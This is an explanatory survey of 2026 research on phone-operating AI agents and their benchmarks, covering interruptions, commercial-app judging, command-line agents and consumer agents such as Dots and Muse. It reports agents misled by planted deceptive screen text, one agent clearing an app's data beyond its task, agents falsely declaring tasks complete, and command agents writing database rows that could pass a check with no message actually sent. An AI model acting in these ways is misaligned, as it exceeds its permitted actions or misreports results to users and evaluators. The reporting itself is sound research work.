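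The top agents have almost no room left to improve on AndroidWorld. AGI-0 failed three tasks, AutoDevice six and DroidRun ten. AutoDevice, DroidRun and FinalRun all failed a task that requires watching a video and writing down the text shown in each frame. An agent that takes a screenshot only after each action can easily miss a frame, so this task tests how the agent observes the screen more than how well it reasons. A new agent could gain a point or two by handling such special cases without being any better at ordinary tasks.

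AndroidWorld still works well for comparing agents at lower scores. MAI-UI-8B scored 70.7%, against 47.6% for the untrained model it started from, and the benchmark also showed how much the small models' scores fell when Dong and colleagues ran them on a phone. Differences that large don't depend on the choice of random seed. Developers can also use the benchmark to check that a cheaper or compressed version of an agent hasn't lost basic skills.

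AndroidWorld can't show whether an agent that scores 90% would do as well in the apps people use most. Rawles and colleagues argue that its open-source apps are often harder, because popular apps have more polished interfaces and more shortcuts. But popular apps also have logins, advertisements and content that changes by the hour, which AndroidWorld avoids. Developers have started to emphasise other tests. When Alibaba launched Qwen-UI-Agent in August 2026, the Chinese technology news report *阿里发布Qwen-UI-Agent，移动端基准超越GPT 5.6与Claude Opus 4.8* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gave the agent's scores on three newer phone benchmarks, one run on physical phones, but none on AndroidWorld.

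## 2026: tests with interruptions, everyday apps and longer tasks

The emulated phone in AndroidWorld shows no advertisements and receives no unexpected messages. In 2026 several groups added such interruptions to their tests, while others tested agents on commercial apps or much longer tasks, and scores fell sharply. Six of Alibaba's GUI-Owl models scored 13 to 25 percentage points lower when tested with interruptions and changed screen settings. Mobile-Agent-v3, which completes 73% of AndroidWorld's tasks, completed only 29% of longer tasks in the same apps.

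### AndroidWorld with disturbances

*D-GARA* tested agents with permission dialogs, battery warnings and update prompts in November 2025. AndroidReality, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, covers more kinds of trouble. It inserts a program between the agent and AndroidWorld's emulator but keeps the original tasks and the code that checks them. The program can interfere in three places:

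- In what the agent sees, it changes the font size, display density, color theme or date format, turns the screen sideways, or shows a half-loaded page.
- Between screens, it inserts advertisements, consent forms, security warnings, message notifications and update prompts.
- When the agent acts, it delays or drops the action, freezes the app, or throws the agent back to the home screen.

Each of the 116 tasks includes one of 24 disturbances, and every model gets the same disturbance on a given task. Agents may take up to 20 times as many steps as a person needed, so closing a pop-up shouldn't by itself make them exceed the limit.

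| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 33.0% (copied) | 25.9% | 7.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.2% (copied) | 27.6% | 36.6 |

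The UI-TARS totals with disturbances are calculated from the scores for each kind of disturbance. Liu and colleagues took the scores without disturbances from an earlier paper, and the 64.2% probably belongs to a different model. *AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists it as the score of the UI-TARS-1.5 that ByteDance offers as an online service. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version completed only 29.7% of an enlarged set of AndroidWorld tasks, even with three tries at each. So most of the 37-point drop probably comes from comparing a large model with a small one.

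The GUI-Owl results are more reliable because both scores come from the same setup. Larger models' scores did not drop less, and the largest GUI-Owl-1.5 model's score dropped the most.

Some ordinary changes lowered success the most. A message notification cut the average success of the six GUI-Owl models from 73% to 13%, though apparently on only five tasks. A more compact display, with the density lowered by 15% and the size by 6%, cut it from 59% to 13% on about eight tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the agents often kept tapping where a button would have been in the normal layout. This is odd because the models receive a new screenshot at every step, and it suggests that they rely partly on where things usually are.

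Dropped and delayed actions generally hurt less, because an agent that sees no change tends to repeat its tap anyway. (GUI-Owl-1.5-8B is an exception. It lost 20 points to disturbed actions and 14 to changes in what it saw.)

### Four kinds of failure

Liu and colleagues went through the failed runs by hand and sorted most of the failures that the disturbances caused into four types.

- Repeating a tap that misses. The agent had to move an "X" to the corner of a grid with on-screen buttons. Its tap missed the "Right" button in the altered layout, and it repeated the same tap until it ran out of steps.
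- Not noticing that an action failed. While adding a contact under a smaller font, the agent typed the phone number into the "Company" field and saved the contact.
- Getting drawn into an interruption. The agent had to delete three recipes, but a fake security warning appeared. It pressed "Continue", ticked boxes on page after page, and never opened the recipe app.
- Forgetting the task afterwards. The agent was setting the screen brightness to maximum when a message arrived. It dismissed the notification, found itself on the home screen, and declared the task complete.

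The brightness example is the most worrying of these because the agent handled the interruption correctly but still lost track of its task.

### A check before every action

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Before each action, the same model uses the current screenshot and recent history to answer four questions, one for each type of failure: whether the agent is stuck in a loop, whether the last action had its intended effect, whether something unrelated is covering the screen, and whether the screen still belongs to the task.

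If an answer reveals a problem, the program starts a short recovery session with a narrow goal. For a pop-up, the model may only close it or get past it, not engage with its content. Once the problem is gone, or the session reaches its limit, the agent returns to the task. A simple rule also starts a recovery when several steps in a row are identical, which catches loops that the model overlooks.

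With GUI-Owl-7B, the check reduced failures from 60 to 50 of the 116 tasks with disturbances, and from 44 to 35 without them. The results table implies 42 failures without disturbances before the check, not 44, so the gain there may be seven tasks instead of nine. In either case, the check helped about as much without disturbances as with them. It improved the agent in general, but the agent still failed 15 more tasks when there were disturbances. These results may slightly overstate the benefit, because Liu and colleagues drew the four questions from failures on the same tasks.

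The reflection agent in Mobile-Agent-v2 (2024) compared the screens before and after each operation and judged only that operation. In the brightness example, it would probably have approved dismissing the notification, since that worked as intended. The newer check tests whether the resulting screen still fits the task, so it sent the agent back to the brightness slider. Reflection helped Mobile-Agent-v2 complete four more of 88 tasks. The larger gain here may come from better criteria, but it may also reflect the small size of GUI-Owl-7B, since Guo and colleagues had already found that small phone agents benefit a lot from a separate check.

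### Judging apps that keep their records hidden

AndroidWorld's software can look up a sent message in the phone's database. A commercial taxi or shopping app keeps its records on the company's servers, so Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidDaily*, judge success from what appears on the screen. Their benchmark, released in May 2026, has 350 tasks in 94 closed commercial apps, including the video app Douyin and the video editor CapCut. It runs on real phones, with a person watching. (An earlier version, in *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), had 235 whole tasks, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.)

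Every task comes with a written guideline in three parts. Suppose the request is to find out what a luxury car to the airport costs, without booking it. The guideline might look like this invented example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Required operations | Enter the right pickup point and destination, and select the luxury class. |
| Quality of the output | Report the price shown for that class. |
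| Forbidden actions | Do not confirm the ride or pay. |

GRADE, the automatic judge, reviews the run's screenshots in order and records anything relevant, since the price may appear in only one. It then checks these records against the three parts and returns a verdict. Sui and colleagues compared its verdicts with labels that people had checked in three rounds.

| | People judged it a success | People judged it a failure |
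|---|---|---|
| GRADE judged it a success | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE judged it a failure | 25 | 580 |

GRADE agreed with people on 768 of 879 runs (87.37%), but most of the runs were failures, so a judge that marked every run a failure would have agreed with people 76% of the time. Almost a third of GRADE's "success" verdicts were wrong, and it put the overall success rate at 31%, compared with 24% according to people.

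Judging these runs is hard for people too. On 100 visually ambiguous runs, GRADE matched the carefully checked labels 73% of the time. Five non-experts given the same guidelines matched the labels 56% to 67% of the time.

The table shows six of the 12 models that Sui and colleagues tested, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Success rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 14.7 |
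| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.6% | 30.0 |
| Seed1.8 | 46.3% | 7.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.3% | 7.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 21.6% | 25.6 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 9.7% | 2.6 |

GRADE's mistakes affect these scores unevenly. If its error rates were the same for every agent, Gemini 3 Flash's true score would be about 65%, and an agent that scored 30% would have a true score of about 23%. The rates can't be exactly the same, because false successes alone would then have given MAI-UI-8B a higher score than the 9.7% it got. GRADE also ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so a Gemini model judged the two Gemini models at the top.

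Even so, the differences between the models are too large to attribute to the judge. MAI-UI-8B had completed 70.7% of AndroidWorld's tasks in Alibaba's own test. Sui and colleagues say much of the gap comes from how well the models recover from problems such as a slow page or a pop-up. The leading general models more often backtracked or made a new plan, whereas the models trained to operate screens tended to continue with the wrong approach or repeat the same steps.

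They also describe a more puzzling failure. One model had to select pizza on a screen that had none, and tapped a picture of scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When asked a plain question about the same screen, it correctly answered that there was no pizza. The instructions and history given to a model acting as an agent can evidently make it worse at recognizing what is on the screen.

The best models mostly had trouble with speed. In one run, an agent chose a cinema from a list, but new content pushed the list down before the tap arrived, so the tap opened something else. Gemini 3 Pro often hit the 40-minute limit on long tasks. Its success rate fell from 63.0% on single-app tasks to 41.9% on multi-app tasks, while the faster Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 62.7% to 59.5%.

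### Longer tasks

Tian and colleagues wrote 19 longer tasks, averaging more than 30 steps, for AndroidWorld's apps. Some combine different jobs, such as reading a to-do list and completing each item on it. Others repeat one job 10 or 20 times. In one run, Mobile-Agent-v3 completed two of three to-do items, then stopped because it wrongly assessed the task as complete.

Their own agent, AgentProg, begins by writing a program in ordinary language. For the to-do list, it might be:

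1. Open the note and record its items as {task_list}.
2. For each {task_item} in {task_list}, complete the item.

The names in braces are variables, and their contents stay in the model's prompt throughout the task. When the agent moves on to the next item, the program drops the screens and actions from the previous one, which keeps the changing part of the prompt at about 9,000 tokens even after 50 steps. If the agent returns to a step it has already carried out, the program retrieves what happened last time.

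AgentProg also keeps a description of the current state it expects, including things the screen doesn't show, such as the contents of the clipboard, and compares it with each new screenshot. If the phone jumps to the home screen while the agent is filling in a contact form, the agent notes that the form is lost and starts it again.

| Agent | Backbone | AndroidWorld | 19 longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
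| M3A, with screenshots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7% | 28.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | GUI-Owl-32B | 73.3% | 28.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Its own model | 64.2% | 36.8% |
| AgentProg | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 68.4% |

AgentProg's lead over Mobile-Agent-v3 on the longer tasks is 13 tasks to five and a half, with the half presumably from partial credit. The two have different backbones, so M3A, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a better comparison, and it did no better than Mobile-Agent-v3. AgentProg also used UI-TARS-1.5 to locate its targets, but that can't explain the whole lead, because removing the description of what should be true cut its score to 35.1%. It scored 39.5% when it didn't drop old steps and 50.0% without the declared variables.

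The test has only 19 tasks, and tasks that repeat a job 20 times suit AgentProg because it writes loops. AgentProg is also slow. On the tasks that all three of the best agents solved, it averaged 44 minutes, compared with 27 for Mobile-Agent-v3 and five for UI-TARS-1.5. AndroidDaily would have stopped a run that long. Tian and colleagues argue that people will run such long tasks in the background, where accuracy matters more than speed.

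### Personal requests

PSPA-Bench has 12,855 personalised instructions for 22 apps. Real records of phone use are private, so Nie and colleagues invented 100 users and generated the instructions from templates. One template tells the agent to search a shopping app for a type of product within a price range and add the top result to the cart. The product type and price range come from the invented user's profile. Mobile-Agent-E did slightly better on the benchmark than AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-v2.

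Each template has a graph of the steps a task requires and the orders in which an agent can take them. A language model matches the agent's actions to the graph and finds the route that fits best, so an agent can earn credit for part of a task. The graph separates steps that are the same for everyone from those that depend on the user's preferences. Mobile-Agent-E completed 62.1% of the preference-dependent steps in simple tasks and 43.5% in complex ones, slightly below its completion rates for all steps.

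In the shopping template, though, the instruction states the preference, so an agent can do well by following a detailed request without knowing anything about the user. Nie and colleagues also wrote vaguer versions, which are closer to the requests people expect a personal assistant to handle.

### Misleading text on the screen

An agent reads whatever is on the screen, including text that strangers wrote. In *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents on screens where some of that text was deceptive. They changed only content that other people could legitimately supply, such as posts, messages and product listings, not the apps or the phone's system. The added text averaged ten tokens and misled the agents in 42.0% of cases in live tasks and 36.1% on recorded screens.

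These figures measure how easily an agent goes wrong when somebody tries to make it fail. They don't show how often it would go wrong in ordinary use, because most content on a phone is harmless. The consequences can be serious. In one case, an agent told to delete some recipes decided to clear the app's data instead.

Giving agents screenshots made them better at their tasks but also easier to mislead. Training on deceptive examples helped only a little, and the choice of backbone model mattered more. Claude models were the hardest to mislead, and GPT-5 came close to them and did much better than GPT-4o. UI-TARS-1.5 was misled in nearly 10% of cases. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same threat.

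### Do stronger models cope better?

GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o suggests that they do, at least with deceptive text. For interruptions and mishaps, the best evidence comes from Gan and colleagues, who ran 16 models on 236 tasks. They added pop-ups, hid parts of the screen and froze apps. They also imitated an agent's mistakes, for example by moving a tap away from its target. A model passed a task if it succeeded in any of three tries.

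| | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 93.4% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 66.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 63.6% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.8% | 32.7% | 24% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 64.8% | 60.5% | 7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 47.7% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 lost less than its smaller version, but every model lost more than people, who faced only the disturbances that make sense for a person. The small GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost the least of the models in the table, so general ability doesn't fully explain the differences. But it still lost 20 points on AndroidReality, which allows only one try and sometimes changes the screen layout for the whole task. Such a change may be harder to cope with than a passing pop-up.

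Training can close part of the gap. When Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B on tasks with unexpected windows, its success rate on such tasks rose from 43.2% to 54.2%, compared with 45.3% after training on ordinary tasks. The same kind of training barely helped when the agent was caught in a loop, raising success only from 35.6% to 36.4%. Gan and colleagues think the model gives too much weight to the current screen and too little to what came before.

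A strong model also doesn't make an older framework robust to interruptions. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) ran AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E on GPT-5.5, with three tries at each of 35 phone tasks and at most ten steps per try. Each agent completed 14 tasks without disturbances. With disturbances such as incoming calls, promotions and larger text, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent three. The six-task difference is small, but it fits the agents' designs, since Mobile-Agent-E checks each action and changes its plan after repeated failures.

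The disturbances in that test made the agents less safe, even though they were not attacks. Without disturbances, neither Mobile-Agent-E nor AppAgent did anything on the phone that the judge, also GPT-5.5, considered unsafe. With them, 20% of Mobile-Agent-E's runs and 46% of AppAgent's included an unsafe action or consequence. On the web tasks, the rate for Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 1.4% to 21.4%. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so it is unclear whether their much better pointing makes them steadier on a phone with disturbances.

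## 2026: agents that use commands and program interfaces as well as the screen

AppAgent's designers chose the screen in 2023 because tapping needs no access to an app's internals and works on any app a person can use. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Tapping to Hopping*, accept that argument but point out that an agent has to pass through every screen on the way to its target, and each extra screen is another chance to make a mistake. Phones also accept typed commands, and many apps have entry points meant for other software. Experiments from 2026 suggest that an agent does best when it uses these together with the screen, while the case for using commands alone is much weaker.

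### One deletion, by taps and by commands

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* whether a phone agent needs the screen at all. Their command agents use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that lets a developer control a phone by typing commands on a connected computer. One example task is to delete the video backup_funny_zebra.mp4 from the Movies folder.

| Phase | By taps | By commands |
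|---|---|---|
| Find the file | Open the Files app, go through its menu to Movies, search for the name | `ls` lists the folder |
| Delete it | Delete the file and confirm | `rm` removes it |
| Check | Look for the file again | `ls` lists the folder again |
| Total steps | 7 | 3 |

An agent that taps from a connected computer, as AppAgent does, also uses ADB, so in both cases the phone's owner has to turn on debugging and trust the computer. The tapping agent then deletes the file through the Files app, which requires confirmation, while the `rm` command deletes it without confirmation. Gu and colleagues warn that commands on a real phone would reach private data without the permission prompts that ordinary apps have to show.

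Many other tasks need data that apps keep in private databases, such as recipes and expenses. ADB normally can't open these databases unless the owner has rooted the phone, which removes Android's barriers between apps. The MobileWorld test phone was already rooted, and the command agents could also query the servers behind its chat and social media apps. Slack's users don't have that kind of access to Slack's servers, so the MobileWorld scores for commands partly reflect access that a real agent wouldn't have.

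### A strong model with commands against smaller ones with screens

Gu and colleagues compared three programming agents, which had no special training for phones, with three open models that worked from the screen. The programming agents received only text and could not take screenshots or tap. Each score below is the average of three runs, and the MobileWorld column covers 117 tasks that don't require the user's help or outside tools.

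| Agent | Acts by | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Commands | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | Commands | 55.2% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | 68.1% | 26.3% |
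| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | 57.8% | 13.3% |

Gu and colleagues say the two groups were meant to differ mainly in how they act. But the winner ran on one of the leading commercial models, while the screen agents ran on much smaller open ones. On MobileWorld's public leaderboard, which the paper reproduces in an appendix, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 56.4% when it works from screenshots, about five tasks more than it completed with commands. The software around the model differed, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but it gives no sign that Claude works better without the screen.

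Agents cannot complete some tasks with commands alone. Gu and colleagues wrote reference solutions and found that commands could solve 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of the 117 from MobileWorld. The rest include taking a photograph, drawing, copying expenses from a picture of them, and finding the picture of a tiger among several images. An agent that used only commands could therefore score at most 88.8% on AndroidWorld, below the 97.4% that AGI-0 achieved from screenshots.

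Going by the published percentages, GUI-Owl completed about 12 of the 16 MobileWorld tasks that can't be solved with commands, while Claude Code completed none. Claude Code completed 60.1% of the other 101 tasks, compared with 38.1% for GUI-Owl. An agent that could choose between commands and the screen would have an advantage.

Screen agents and command agents also fail differently. In 27% of the classified failures by screen agents on AndroidWorld, the agent repeated one action until it ran out of steps. Command agents' most common failure, at 21%, was writing to a database that the app doesn't read.

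That second fault points to a weakness in the test. A command agent asked to text Maria could insert a row into the phone's database recording a sent message. AndroidWorld's check looks for a matching message, so it would probably pass even though Maria would receive nothing. Some agents did write text messages straight into a database, but failed because they picked the wrong one. It is unclear how many successful runs took a similar shortcut.

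### Tasks that suit commands

Gu and colleagues also wrote 45 tasks that they expected to favour commands. Three phone users rated the wording of each task for realism, and the researchers then ran each task three times with different details.

| Type of task | Example | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, screen | MiniMax M2.7, commands | Opus 4.7, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk changes | Delete all app installation files in Downloads | 46.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
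| Filtering | Find expenses above the user's average | 40.0% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Totals and rankings | Name the three largest expense categories | 43.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Several apps | Find who sent texts during yesterday's meetings | 11.1% | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| Phone data | List apps with permission to use the location | 16.7% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All 45 | | 33.3% | 66.7% | 68.9% |

The MiniMax column is the most informative because it rules out a stronger model as the explanation. With the same software around it, MiniMax M2.7 scored 57% or 58% on AndroidWorld, compared with GUI-Owl's 69.3%, but in this table it completed twice as many tasks as GUI-Owl. A database query can add up a month of expenses in one step, while a screen agent has to scroll through them and remember the amounts.

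The paper exaggerates when it says that no sequence of taps can fulfil these requests. MAI-UI-8B completed 57% of the bulk changes by tapping, and Android's settings list the apps that are allowed to use the location. The tasks show that commands are better for some jobs, but they don't measure how often people want those jobs done.

### The same model with and without shortcuts

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, made a fairer comparison by keeping one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and changing only what it could use besides the screen. They tested it on 335 tasks from AndroidWorld and two other benchmarks and averaged the scores over three runs.

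| Available to the agent | AndroidWorld | All tasks | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 69.8% | 74.7% | 8.1 |
| Screen and notes from exploring the apps | 66.7% | 71.4% | 8.3 |
| Screen and commands | 74.4% | 77.0% | 7.8 |
| Screen and ready-made functions | 77.3% | 79.2% | 6.5 |

The functions added about 15 completed tasks and cut the number of steps by a fifth. Plain commands added about eight tasks, which is within the variation between runs. The notes, which resemble AppAgent's exploration documents, didn't help, perhaps because a newer model already knows how most of these apps work. Scores with the notes varied too much between runs to show that the notes did harm.

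A model read a description of where each app stores its data, then wrote the functions as short Python programs for operations such as creating or deleting a calendar event. It tested related functions in sequence, for example by creating an entry, reading it back and deleting it, and repaired those that failed. Of the 121 proposed functions, 113 eventually passed. People still had to write the descriptions of the apps' data, and the functions need access to that data, so the method would be hard to use with a closed commercial app.

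Deeplinks, which are addresses that open a particular page inside an app, avoid that problem, and many Android apps already have them. One link can open a list of flights with the cities and dates filled in. Sun and colleagues extracted possible links from 26 commercial apps, tried them on real phones, and kept 1,251 that worked, each with a description of the page it opens. Their agent, GUI-Hopper, receives up to ten relevant links per task. After the agent uses one, the program checks whether the right page has opened, and the agent returns to tapping if it hasn't.

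GUI-Hopper completed more MobileWorld tasks in fewer steps than a similar agent that could only tap. It still had an advantage when Sun and colleagues removed its access to links, so part of the gain came from its training.

### MobileWorld tests whether agents ask for help

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published *MobileWorld*, a benchmark of 201 tasks in 20 apps, with 62% of the tasks involving more than one app. The same GPT-5 agent took an average of 27.8 steps per task on MobileWorld, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. To check results reliably, they replaced commercial services with open-source ones that they could run themselves, such as Mattermost in place of Slack.

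The benchmark has 116 ordinary screen tasks and two newer kinds. In 45 tasks, the instruction leaves out something essential. For example, the agent might have to email Kevin, whose address isn't on the phone, so it should ask the user for it. GPT-4.1 plays the user and answers only relevant questions. The other 40 tasks involve outside tools, which the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. In one, the agent uses a tool to fetch a document from the code-hosting site GitHub, then posts a summary in Mattermost by tapping and typing.

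The first three agents below each have a small grounding model to locate targets.

| Agent | Screen only | Ask the user | Outside tools | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 48.6% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 26.3% | 32.4% | Not tested | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.8% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 9.5% |

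(The columns don't quite add up. Weighted by the number of tasks, GPT-5's three scores would give about 55% overall, and no whole number of successes out of 40 makes 51.6%. Some of the percentages probably leave out a few tasks.)

Gemini 3 Pro did badly on tasks that required asking the user questions. It averaged 0.36 questions per such task, compared with 1.11 for GPT-5. In one failed run, a user wanted the driving distance to Tianjin from their hometown, and an agent assumed the hometown was Shanghai instead of asking.

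Asking about everything would be annoying, so Kong and colleagues also scored the quality of the questions:

*Q* = Σ(*s*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ) ÷ (*N* + *M*)

For each of the *N* tasks that require a question, *s*ᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *c*ᵢ is the number of questions it asked. A task counts as 0 if the agent asked nothing. *M* is the number of other tasks in which the agent asked a question. An agent gets a full point for succeeding after one question and half a point for succeeding after two, and needless questions on other tasks lower its average. GPT-5 scored 0.40 and Gemini 0.19. UI-TARS-1.5 asked more questions than GPT-5 but scored 0.13.

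On the tool tasks, Qwen3-VL-235B called tools about as often as GPT-5, but many of its calls failed because it got the tool's name or settings wrong. A working tool can also return too much text. When one agent needed a few numbers from a research paper, the tool returned the entire paper, about 20,000 tokens, and the agent couldn't find the numbers in it.

These results are a year old, and newer models do much better, at least on the screen tasks. But agents in public use now rely heavily on both skills that MobileWorld added.

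### Dots, Muse and assistants built into phones

OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each of OpenAI's agents, called Dots, runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. A Dot can also connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Users choose what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

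A Dot therefore has both a browser and connected accounts. It works on its own computer, whereas AppAgent and Mobile-Agent tap through apps on the user's phone.

Meta's agent, Muse, runs in a private virtual machine, a simulated computer set aside for one user. According to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), a second agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that Muse does only what the user has approved. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) describes Muse ordering groceries online and calling customer service, and reports that some experts are concerned about privacy.

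Muse also uses connected accounts. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that connecting a shop, letting Muse read an inbox and authorising a purchase are separate permissions. Meta says that every purchase needs its own approval, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a payment card. This lets the user catch a mistake before it costs money, much as a confirmation box lets a user stop a deletion that `rm` would carry out without asking.

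Assistants built into phones still rely mostly on functions that app developers register through interfaces such as Apple's App Intents and Google's App Actions. But Sun and colleagues cite research showing that some phone makers' assistants already use deeplinks to skip screens.

Shops can refuse agents too. In September, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse, then blocked the agent from shopping there, citing security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes this as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer when an agent does the buying. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent working through the screen may therefore still need the app maker's permission,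 even if it doesn't need the app maker's help, as the 2023 argument held.
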